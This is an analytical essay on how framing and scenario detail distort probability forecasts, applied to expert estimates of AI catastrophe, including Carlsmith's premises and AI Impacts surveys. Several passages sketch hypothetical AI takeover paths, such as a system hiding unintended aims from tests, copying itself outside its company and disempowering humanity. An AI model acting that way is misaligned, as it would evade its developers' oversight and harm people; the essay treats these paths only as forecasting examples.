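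Suppose a forecaster's support for "an AI catastrophe this century" is 2 and her support for "no AI catastrophe" is 8. Her judged probability of catastrophe is 2/10, or 20%. Someone then replaces the first description with a list of four kinds of catastrophe that covers the same outcomes, and her support for it rises to 3. Her answer becomes 3/11, or 27%, though she has learned nothing. She then judges each of the four separately. Each has a support of 1, and "anything else" has a support of 9, so she gives each a probability of 10%. If no two can happen together, her estimates add up to a 40% probability of catastrophe.

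The last total is so high because, when she considers the first kind of catastrophe, she groups the other three under "anything else" and gives them less weight than she would if she considered them one by one. She does the same with each of the other kinds. The problem doesn't show up in a question with only two answers, because the formula always makes the probabilities of A and B add up to 100%.

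In the first version of the theory, the support for a list equalled the combined support for its items. Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997), in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*, found that the list often has less support than that, because people partly merge the items again when they judge the list as a whole. In their revised version, "homicide" has no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger", and that list has no more support than its two items combined when people judge them separately. This is why the example has three totals.

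Unpacking an outcome into its components tends to improve an estimate that was too low and worsen one that was too high. Tversky and Koehler asked students what share of American deaths had various causes. The students put natural causes at 58%, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%, closer to the true figure of about 92%. They put unnatural causes at 32%, but their separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%, much further from the true figure of about 8%.

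A listener might also treat a list as a hint, assuming that nobody would mention cancer unless it mattered. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with exactly that many children. Nobody could think that a phone number was a hint, but the average estimates for the ten digits still added up to far more than 100%.

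Unpacking a category into examples can also lower its estimated probability. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that people thought death from disease less likely when the description listed a few uncommon diseases followed by "or any other disease". Thinking about unlikely examples seems to make the whole category look less likely. Someone who wants to warn people about AI could therefore make the danger seem less likely by opening with a list of far-fetched disasters, even if the list ends with "or something else".

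### Missing branches and insurance

If people give too little weight to what a description doesn't name, they should also fail to notice when a list is incomplete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. A fault tree divides a failure into branches, such as battery and fuel problems, and each branch into more specific causes. The last branch in their diagram was "all other problems".

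People who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without several of the main branches, to which the first group had attributed about 39% of failures. The second group should therefore have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%. Some people may have filed a missing cause under a remaining branch, but this is unlikely to explain a 33-point gap, and experienced mechanics also failed to allow for what was missing. Splitting one branch into two also made people think it caused more failures, as support theory would later predict.

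Published AI scenarios often come in small sets, such as one in which people keep control, one in which they lose it and one in which progress stalls. A reader who assigns probabilities to them is likely to leave too little for other futures. Given a different set, the same reader would have assigned much of the probability to different futures.

In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay for life insurance on a single flight. People offered an average of about $14 for a policy that covered death from terrorism and about $12 for one that covered death for any reason, even though the second policy pays out in every case that the first does. Because the question asked for a price, dread of terrorism could explain the difference even if people correctly judged which event was more likely. Dread is less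 likely to explain a similar result for hospital insurance in the same project. People would pay about $47 for cover against "any disease or accident" and about $42 for cover against "any reason", and neither phrase is especially frightening. The choices were hypothetical, however, and a price is only indirect evidence of what someone thinks is probable.

### A six-step story and a five-route outcome

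Suppose that a scenario about AI has six steps:

1. A company automates most of its AI research.
2. The resulting system has aims that its developers did not intend.
3. The developers' tests fail to detect this.
4. The company gives the system access to its own computers.
5. The system copies itself to computers outside the company.
6. Governments fail to shut the copies down.

A reader gives each of the six steps in a story about uncontrolled copies of an AI system an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The probability of the whole story is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Because no step seemed doubtful, she may feel that the whole story is about 80% likely. Any names and dates in the story lower its probability further. However, 26% is the probability of this path only, and uncontrolled copies could come about in other ways.

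Next, she estimates the chance that AI will cause a week-long national blackout in the next 20 years. Criminals could use AI to attack the grid, or a hostile government could. The grid operator's own AI system could mismanage demand, a software update written by AI could contain a serious fault, or an AI system under test could break into the control network. She gives each of these five events a 5% chance of happening and causing a blackout, and treats them as independent, so one happening doesn't change the chance of the others. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance of a blackout is about 23%.

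The two answers are nearly equal, although every step of the story looked likely and every route to the blackout looked unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warned that forecasting with scenarios makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem likelier than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing.

The 23% depends on the routes being independent. If no two of them could happen together, the total would be 25%. If all five depended on one hidden weakness in the grid, so that either all of them would happen or none would, it would be 5%. To get a total from a list of routes, a forecaster has to decide how they are related.

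### Carlsmith's chain

The best-known calculation of this kind about AI is by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he considered systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them carry those plans out. He broke the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, given the ones before it:

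| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power | 40% |
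| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

An appendix reduced the argument to three premises: building the systems becomes feasible, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would still want to use, and the dangerous ones then disempower humanity. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI, assigned his own probabilities to these premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Carlsmith and Soares multiplied probabilities for the same three premises, so the form of the argument can't explain the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. They disagreed about how hard it is to make AI safe and how easily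 a dangerous system could disempower humanity.

Even so, multiplying the premises' probabilities makes the answer very sensitive to a forecaster's general level of confidence, so a person who is a little too cautious about every premise ends up with far too low a probability for the conclusion. Six premises at 61% each give 5%, while six at 80% give 26% and six at 90% give 53%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

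Yudkowsky called this way of arriving at misleadingly low probabilities the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him an even chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won. A single success can't prove that 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky thought the method had predictable faults.

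A forecaster has to estimate each stage on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. If Trump has survived four stages, whoever doubted him was probably wrong about the voters, and his chance at the fifth should be much higher than it looked at the start. Yudkowsky thought that people who only imagine those four successes revise their view less than they would if they saw them happen. They may also overlook ways of reaching the outcome that skip a stage. People also prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. If someone divides an outcome with a 90% chance into 24 stages, each stage needs a probability of about 99.6%. A person who gives each of them 95%, which already sounds confident, arrives at 29%.

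Jeff Kaufman, a blogger, had used the method to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing a dead person in the hope of later revival, would work. Yudkowsky called this estimate an especially bad case of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had estimated each stage given the earlier ones, and that he had not left out any important alternative because he could see only one serious route to revival. He also said he had wanted cryonics to work and had not been looking for reasons to say no. He accepted that it is hard to imagine an unlikely series of successes and revise one's view far enough. But he thought that breaking a question down is still better than guessing at the whole, and pointed out that businesses routinely do this when they estimate how many people will get through each stage of becoming a customer.

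Kaufman is right that the arithmetic is sound. The probability that several things all happen is always the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. But in his business example, a company can count how many people got through each stage last month and correct its estimates if the total is wrong. Nobody has such counts for Carlsmith's premises about AI catastrophe, so the errors that Yudkowsky described can go unnoticed.

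Carlsmith made each estimate conditional on the earlier premises, so Yudkowsky's objection about conditional probabilities doesn't apply to him. The objection about alternative routes is stronger. Soares said he would add some probability for catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises, and Carlsmith suggested examples in his replies. People might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. They might also find that safe AI is easy to build and still get it wrong. Multiplying the premises' probabilities therefore gives the probability only of catastrophes that fit the premises, and the total probability of catastrophe must be at least as high.

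### Does ruin have many routes?

Soares has since argued that survival requires many things to go right, so it is a mistake to estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe. In his view, researchers have to solve the technical problem of making AI safe in time. The organisation that first builds a very powerful system has to care about safety, recognise a false solution and keep its methods from leaking. Governments must not get in the way. He thinks a failure at any of these points is enough for ruin, and he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%.

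This is the multiple-stage method applied to the opposite outcome, and it has the same weakness. Suppose survival has six requirements, and there is a 20% chance that people are competent at dealing with AI. If they are competent, they have a 90% chance of meeting each requirement. If they aren't, they have a 20% chance. The overall chance of meeting any one requirement is then 34%, and multiplying six of these chances together gives a survival chance of 0.15%. The correct answer is about 10.6%, almost all of it from the case where people are competent and therefore tend to meet all the requirements together.

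Soares recognised this problem, writing that his requirements are correlated and that no list, however long, can push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thought that chance was small, largely because governments had handled COVID-19 so badly. The argument also holds only if ruin is the default outcome whenever people fail to meet a requirement. Someone who thinks people could defeat or contain an early hostile system will see a way to survive that isn't on the list.

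Some claims within the case for ruin could be true in many ways. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies this idea to the claim that an AI capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform people. Speed, mathematical ability or any of several other advantages might be enough, so it is hard to refute the claim by casting doubt on one of them. But the advantages may share a weakness, since neither faster thinking nor better mathematics may be enough if progress depends on slow laboratory experiments. The argument also concerns only what such a system could do, so it doesn't support premises about what the system would try to do.

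Long lists of routes can mislead, as long lists of stages do. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that anyone can inflate an outcome's probability by splitting it into many routes and slightly overestimating each. If a disaster has 20 independent routes, each with a 1% chance, its true probability is 18%. A forecaster who feels she can't reasonably go below 5% for any route arrives at 64%. Support theory gives a reason to expect this error, since people who judge the parts of an outcome separately tend to assign them too much probability in total. Kaufman suggested a check for a similar inconsistency. Someone who gives a 50% chance to war with Russia, 50% to war with China and 50% to war in general has to change one of the figures, unless she thinks neither war would happen without the other.

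A forecaster can similarly check her estimate of AI catastrophe by also estimating the chance of avoiding it. If she gives 60% to each of six premises for catastrophe, multiplying them gives a little under 5%. If she also gives 60% to each of six requirements for avoiding catastrophe by the same date, she again gets a little under 5%. One of the two outcomes must happen, so her answers leave about 90% of the probability unaccounted for. To correct this, she has to revisit the individual estimates and ask which were too low, and which of the listed conditions weren't necessary for the outcome.

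## Are expert forecasters misled by scenarios?

Scenarios can lead professional forecasters and political experts to make the same errors as students. In one set of exercises, specialists did worse than professionals from other fields. Yet business planners have used scenarios for decades to counter overconfidence, and a little evidence suggests that this can work. The effect seems to depend largely on how good a person's estimates were beforehand and on what they are estimating.

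### The forecasting congress in Istanbul

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul to estimate the chances of events in 1983. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Poland was then under martial law, so an invasion was easy to imagine.

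The average estimate was 0.14% for the diplomatic break and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. A second pair of questions produced a smaller gap. The forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning the prices adds less.

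The first gap is more than threefold, but the forecasters had to choose from nine fixed answers, the lowest of which were "less than 0.01%", 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%. The two averages are close to the neighbouring answers 0.1% and 0.5%, so including the invasion raised the typical forecaster's answer by about one step. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the study does not measure its size precisely.

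It is also unclear whether the scenario made anyone's forecast worse. Together the two averages break the conjunction rule, but raising the average for the break alone would remove the contradiction just as well as lowering the average for the scenario. Some forecasters who judged the break alone may have set their estimates too low because they couldn't think of how it might happen. Neither event happened in 1983, but that can't show which of two such small probabilities was better.

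These forecasters presumably knew the rule, but each saw only one version of the question, so nothing prompted them to apply it. Tversky and Kahneman found that people with statistical training did better than others on the Linda problem only when the relation between the two statements was easy to see. When they confronted 24 physicians with conjunction errors the physicians had made about patients, most seemed surprised and dismayed at having made such an elementary mistake, and they did not defend their answers.

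### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics, and published the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. They usually judged three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Their forecasts were barely better than giving every outcome a one-in-three chance.

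The more accurate experts differed from the rest mainly in how they thought. Tetlock called some experts hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and others foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were better forecasters and more willing to change their minds. When an outcome surprised them, they revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

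Consultants who sell scenario exercises promise to reduce overconfidence by getting clients to imagine a wider range of futures. If they are right, hedgehogs should benefit most, because the exercise would make them think more like foxes. Tetlock tried the technique on his experts, using the future of the Japanese economy and the possible secession of Quebec from Canada. In the Canadian exercise, the experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes. They then gave probabilities for a branching set of more specific futures, which combined election results for the separatist party, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony.

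The experts' first answers added up to about 100%, as they should. Their answers for the branches added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' answers to 209%. Support theory predicts totals above 100% when people judge the parts of an outcome separately, but it does not predict higher totals for better forecasters. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was also larger for specialists than for professionals judging outside their field, and larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity. It grew as the scenarios became more detailed.

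An open mind could make this error worse. Suppose a hedgehog and a fox both specialise in Canada. The hedgehog is convinced that rich democracies do not break up. He reads a scenario in which Quebec leaves, the Atlantic provinces cling to Ontario and Alberta turns towards the United States. He rejects the first step, so the others have no effect on him. The fox can see how Quebec might leave. She knows enough about Alberta's quarrels with the federal government to add reasons that the scenario left out, and she raises her estimate. She does the same with each new scenario she reads. This would do no harm if she lowered her earlier estimates each time to compensate, but to do that she would have to remember every alternative at once. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted at Econlib (2006), Tetlock wrote that "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities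 in focus."

Scenario exercises often end by asking people to adjust their probabilities until they add up to 100%. This removes the contradiction, but it may not restore the original forecast. Suppose the fox began with an 80% chance that Canada would stay together and a 20% chance that it would break up. After the exercise, her separate estimates imply 85% and 73%, a total of 158%. If she scales both down in proportion, she gets 54% and 46%, so she now thinks a break-up is almost as likely as not, although she first thought it unlikely.

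Something like this happened to Tetlock's foxes. When he pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their earlier forecasts, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had given during the exercise. Collins reports that the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

A total of 158% is wrong whatever happens to Canada, but the loss of accuracy depends on how events turned out, so it is weaker evidence against scenarios. The experts raised their probabilities for events that then did not happen, such as the breakup of Canada. An exercise that makes change seem more likely will usually make forecasts worse when things stay the same and better when they change. If Tetlock had run it on the future of the Soviet Union in 1988, it might have looked very successful. Two subjects are too few to tell how often it would help, and LeCompte describes the evidence on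 accuracy as limited.

Caplan credited the hedgehogs' "dogmatic" scoffing with saving them from embarrassment, and concluded that it is not very hard to make people too open-minded. But the hedgehogs ignored the exercise because it conflicted with what they already believed, so they would probably have scoffed at a good warning too. The exercise therefore harmed the better forecasters while doing little for the hedgehogs, who had more need of help.

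Experts think about the past in much the same way. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2017) found that professional observers of world politics were more likely to reject claims that history nearly took a different course if they had strong theoretical commitments and liked settled explanations. Experts also tend to have hindsight bias, meaning that they remember giving what happened a higher probability than they really did. In exercises described in Tetlock's book, thinking back to the conditions of the time brought their memories partway back towards their real forecasts. But when they imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%, and foxes made this error more than hedgehogs did.

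### Do scenarios make people more or less sure?

Scenario planning usually means writing several contrasting stories about the future and asking how an organisation's plans would fare in each. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it famous. Phadnis et al. (2017) cite a survey in which 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using it by 1981, and companies that planned further ahead used it more. Its advocates often present it as a way to overcome the limits of human judgement, but an extensive search by Phadnis et al. found only three experiments on whether it changes managers' judgement, all with student participants. Two of the experiments tested its effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In Paul Schoemaker's, scenarios widened the ranges people gave for uncertain quantities, while in Kuhn and Sniezek's (1996), scenarios made people more confident.

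Researchers often measure confidence by asking for a range. An experimenter might ask a manager for two oil prices such that she is 90% sure the price in five years will lie between them. If she is well calibrated, about nine in ten of her ranges will contain the true figure. Most people are overconfident, so their ranges are too narrow and miss the true figure far more than one time in ten. The manager may say $70 to $90 at first, and then $40 to $150 after reading scenarios about a war in the Gulf and a long recession. If only half of her earlier ranges contained the true figure, the wider range is an improvement.

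Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, gave an unusual explanation of this benefit. He ran two experiments on ranges and two on whether people's beliefs were consistent with one another, and concluded that scenario planning seems to offset one bias with another. Overconfidence makes people give too little weight to extremes such as war or recession. The conjunction fallacy makes a detailed story about such an extreme seem more likely than it should, which can cancel some of that underweighting.

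If Schoemaker is right, the benefit he described and the harm in Tetlock's exercises could both arise because detail makes neglected futures seem more likely. This improves the estimates of people who had given those futures too little weight, but worsens estimates that were already about right. Foxes had better estimates to begin with, so their accuracy had further to fall.

The two researchers also asked for different kinds of answer. A range for the oil price puts every possibility on one scale, so it contains no separate probabilities that could add up to 158%. Tetlock's experts gave each branch its own probability, so they could raise one without lowering another. A planner who gets sensible ranges from a group of executives could still get probabilities that total more than 100% if she asked the same people how likely each scenario was.

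Differences in measurement might also explain the conflict between Schoemaker's result and Kuhn and Sniezek's. "Confidence" can mean how narrow a range is or how sure the forecaster feels of being right, and these can change independently. A sales manager might first expect to sell between 900 and 1,100 machines. After working through some scenarios, she widens the range to between 700 and 1,400, but feels surer of it than she did of the first because she has thought about what could go wrong. Her confidence has fallen if measured by the width of her range, but risen if measured by her own rating.

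The number of scenarios could also matter, as could whether they point in different directions. A single story about booming demand gives people reasons to expect a boom, and it should raise their confidence for the same reason that imagining a Carter victory did for Carroll's students. Adding a story about a slump gives them reasons to consider both extremes, which should widen their ranges. These explanations are plausible, but two student experiments aren't enough to decide between them. A better test would give some people one scenario and others several, and record both their ranges and how sure they felt.

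### The planners' reply

Scenario planners can object that all these experiments test something they never set out to do, since their scenarios usually carry no probabilities. *The current state of scenario development* (2007), a catalogue of futurists' techniques, begins from two principles: people who do not think deeply and creatively about the future risk being caught unprepared, and because the future is uncertain, they should prepare for several plausible futures as well as the one they expect. By this standard, a scenario can be useful even if it never happens. A company that imagines losing its main supplier may find that it has no second one, and can line one up without deciding whether the chance of losing the first is 2% or 10%.

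Tversky and Kahneman agreed with part of this. They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability. They called scenarios highly misleading only when used as the main way to judge how likely something is.

Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in the Brookings Institution report *The Rise of the Futurists*, describe the divide as one between probabilistic and possibilistic thinking. A probabilistic planner lists the possible outcomes, estimates how likely and how harmful each is, and spends money where it will reduce the expected loss most. This fails if she leaves an outcome off the list or rounds a small probability down to zero. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, American agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act on them because they thought such an attack highly unlikely.

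Possibilistic thinking, a term from the sociologist Lee Clarke, means considering what an event would do, regardless of how likely it is. Montgomery and Nelson consider it suitable for events whose probability is very low or unknown. Their best example is Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. It showed that officials had few policies to choose from, that hospitals could not handle a sudden surge of patients, and that state and federal authorities would clash. Those weaknesses would matter in many epidemics, so the exercise was worthwhile even if a smallpox attack was very unlikely.

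The planners' reply is convincing for exercises like Dark Winter, but people still form beliefs about probability when the numbers are left out. Montgomery and Nelson argue that officials can still fixate on one scenario, or treat the futures they have read about as more likely than others. They cite work by the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher on nuclear planning at RAND, an American research organisation. In 1960, 90% of RAND's scenarios for nuclear war began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for a surprise attack favours weapons that can be launched at short notice, which make an accidental war more likely.

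Priorities also depend on probability, even when nobody writes it down. An organisation can't prepare for every plausible future. If it prepares for four, it can defend choosing those over the others only on the basis of how likely they are, how bad they would be or how many other futures the same preparations would cover. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes efforts to combine scenarios, which set out several possible futures, with probability forecasts, which help decide which preparations come first.

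Montgomery and Nelson's own comments on AI show how hard it is to do without probabilities. They discuss the well-known story of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which ends up exterminating humanity in a war over resources. They call it extraordinarily implausible and complain that it crowds out likelier dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power or harms people. They are comparing probabilities when they call one danger likelier than another. The conjunction rule supports their comparison, because the paperclip story is one example of an AI that harms people. But that also means the two are not competing dangers, and precautions against the general danger may cover the paperclip story too.

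They also recommend that scenarios depart as little as possible from the present, with no major breakthroughs or perfect adoption of new technology. This rule guards against fantasy, and they are right that armies are slow to buy and test new systems. But a planner who applied it strictly in 2020 could easily have excluded today's AI systems, which write working software and carry out long tasks. The rule makes scenarios more believable by keeping them close to the present, so it does little to prepare people for the kind of surprise that scenario planning is meant to address.

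### How far this carries over to AI

None of the experiments above involved forecasts of transformative AI. Their clearest lesson for AI forecasters is that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes should never add up to more than 100%, whatever the subject. An AI researcher who gives separate probabilities to a dozen detailed futures faces the same task as Tetlock's experts. She may also be more easily misled by a scenario than an outsider, because she can fill in the technical steps it leaves out, though she may know no more than other people about the political steps.

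It is harder to say in which direction scenarios distort AI forecasts. The experts Tetlock studied predicted change too readily, and were less accurate than simple formulas that assumed the recent past would continue. In politics, that assumption usually has a clear meaning, such as that a country stays together or a government stays in office. In AI, its meaning depends on the trend. Continued AI progress at the recent pace could bring enormous change, while continued economic growth at the usual rate would produce a world much like the present one. A forecaster who assumes continuity still has to choose between these trends, so she can't use Tetlock's results to judge whether her probability of transformative AI is too high.

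In Schoemaker's account, scenarios help in business planning because people start out overconfident. Someone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive within three years, or sure that it won't arrive this century, would probably benefit from working through several scenarios in which she is wrong. A forecaster who has already spread her probability over many decades has less to gain, and a single detailed story could shift her forecast towards one date.

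AI forecasts also tend to look further ahead than most questions about elections or sales. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, examined experts' long-range forecasts of slow-moving changes such as shifts in national borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage even over shorter periods. The paper also found that the experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The record of today's AI forecasters could depend just as heavily on one or two events.

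## How far do AI forecasts depend on how the question is put?

Small changes in a survey question can move AI researchers' forecasts by decades and double their typical estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Members of the public can be far more sensitive. One change in format lowered their estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. The best evidence comes from surveys that randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. The groups should hold the same views on average, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the question.

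### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which was answered by 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues.

One group estimated when machines, without human help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The instructions told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, cutting, stitching and talking to families. Once machines can do every task better than people, it is hard to see what would keep them from doing every job, so the two dates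 should be close together. In all four surveys, they were more than 50 years apart:

| Survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026. The figures here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio. The gap has narrowed since 2022 but is still several decades long.

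Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the difference. They point out that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the question about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date for all occupations. Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or start to consider what employers would accept instead of what is feasible.

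If picturing a hard case explains the gap, the earlier date may be the biased one. "Every task" includes the hardest tasks, and people who answered that question may not have thought of any. But the hard cases that come to mind may be a poor guide. The researchers most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as the last to be automated, perhaps because people know the awkward parts of their own work best.

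The survey also allowed an indirect forecast, because researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, projected those rates forward and got a median of 19 years to human-level performance in a given area. The direct questions gave 24 years for tasks and 93 for occupations. The forecast for occupations is therefore much later than the other two, although the projection covers only respondents' own areas and assumes that progress will not speed up.

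### A year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also split respondents into two groups that answered in different ways. Half gave the years by which they thought a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within a fixed number of years, which was 10, 20 or 40 for the question about tasks. Researchers who gave years expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities expected the same chance within 34 years.

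Asking for a year and asking for a probability should produce the same forecast. If a researcher thinks there is an even chance by 2040, she must put the chance by 2043 at 50% or more. But she might answer "2040" if asked for a year and "40%" if asked about 2043. She would not notice the conflict, because each researcher sees only one of the questions. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. Their published date of 2047 is a compromise between groups whose answers were 17 years apart.

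Some of the difference could come from the dates and probabilities in the question. Someone asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years may treat that range as a hint about when the event could reasonably happen. She may also avoid very high probabilities, which would push her implied date back. Nobody has tested these explanations on the survey's respondents.

The published results also depend on how AI Impacts combined the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. A researcher who gave a 30% chance within 40 years never named a date for an even chance, so that date came from extending the curve beyond her answers. Tom Adamczewski has since reanalysed the 2023 answers, and according to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, his code is public, so others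 can check how much such choices affect the results.

The question format can also affect whether researchers appear to have changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compared the answers of 49 people surveyed in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined date for machines doing every task moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was statistically significant only among people who gave probabilities, not among those who gave years. With so few people in each group, this does not prove that the formats produced different trends, but it makes the 14-year delay much less certain.

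The later shift towards earlier dates is better supported. In 2022, the two formats combined gave 37 years until AI could do every task. In 2023, each format gave a shorter time than that, even the one that produces later dates. Portfolio does not report the two formats separately for 2024.

### Differently worded risks of extinction

In 2023, AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in three ways and assigned each respondent to one of them. In every version, the outcome was human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

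| What causes the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Adding a deadline lowered the mean slightly, as it should. Asking only about extinction through failure to control AI raised both the mean and the median. But the general question includes that case and others, such as a government using an obedient AI system to build a weapon that kills everyone, so its estimates should be at least as high. AI Impacts had found the same pattern in 2022, with a median of 5% for the general question and 10% for loss of control.

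This resembles unpacking, because the "inability to control" wording names a way AI could cause extinction, while the "future AI advances" wording leaves people to think of one themselves. It is even closer to the terrorism insurance experiment, because the "inability to control" wording names only one way instead of listing them all.

Some people may also have taken the loss of control in the question as given and estimated how likely extinction would be if it happened, as people may have done with the Californian earthquake and flood. That probability could reasonably be higher than the probability of extinction from AI in general.

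Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, and the difference of about three points between the means is larger than chance would usually produce. But that difference does not show how many people would still give the part a higher probability than the whole if they saw both questions together. Experiments on the conjunction fallacy suggest that many would correct themselves.

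The medians exaggerate the difference. Most people who estimate a risk like this choose a round number such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from one round number to the next. About 51% of those who answered the question about control gave at least 10%, just enough to make the median 10%. If two in a hundred of them had chosen 5% instead, the median would probably have fallen below 10%, and the wording would have seemed to matter much less.

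The 2024 results do not show whether the wording still affected the answers. The median for the general question rose to 10%, and its mean was 18.3%, close to the mean of 18.2% across all three versions. These two means were also close in 2023, at 16.2% and 16.6%, because the higher answers about control and the lower ones about the next 100 years nearly cancelled out. The same could have happened in 2024.

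### Asking about one outcome or five

The difference is larger between answers to the catastrophe questions and answers to another question in the same survey. Almost all the respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, the survey's name for machines that can do every task. The effects ranged from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the latter. The mean probability for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, compared with 14.4% to 19.4% when researchers gave a single number for extinction or disempowerment. The median was 5%, so much of the difference came from people who gave high estimates.

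One would expect the 9% to be the higher figure, because the question about five effects assumes that very capable AI exists and its worst category can include disasters other than extinction. Some researchers may think that disempowerment would not be extremely bad, or that weaker systems could cause it, but support theory offers a simpler explanation. When the form lists good, neutral and mildly bad futures, respondents give each a share of the 100%, whereas someone who gives a single number for extinction may neglect those other futures.

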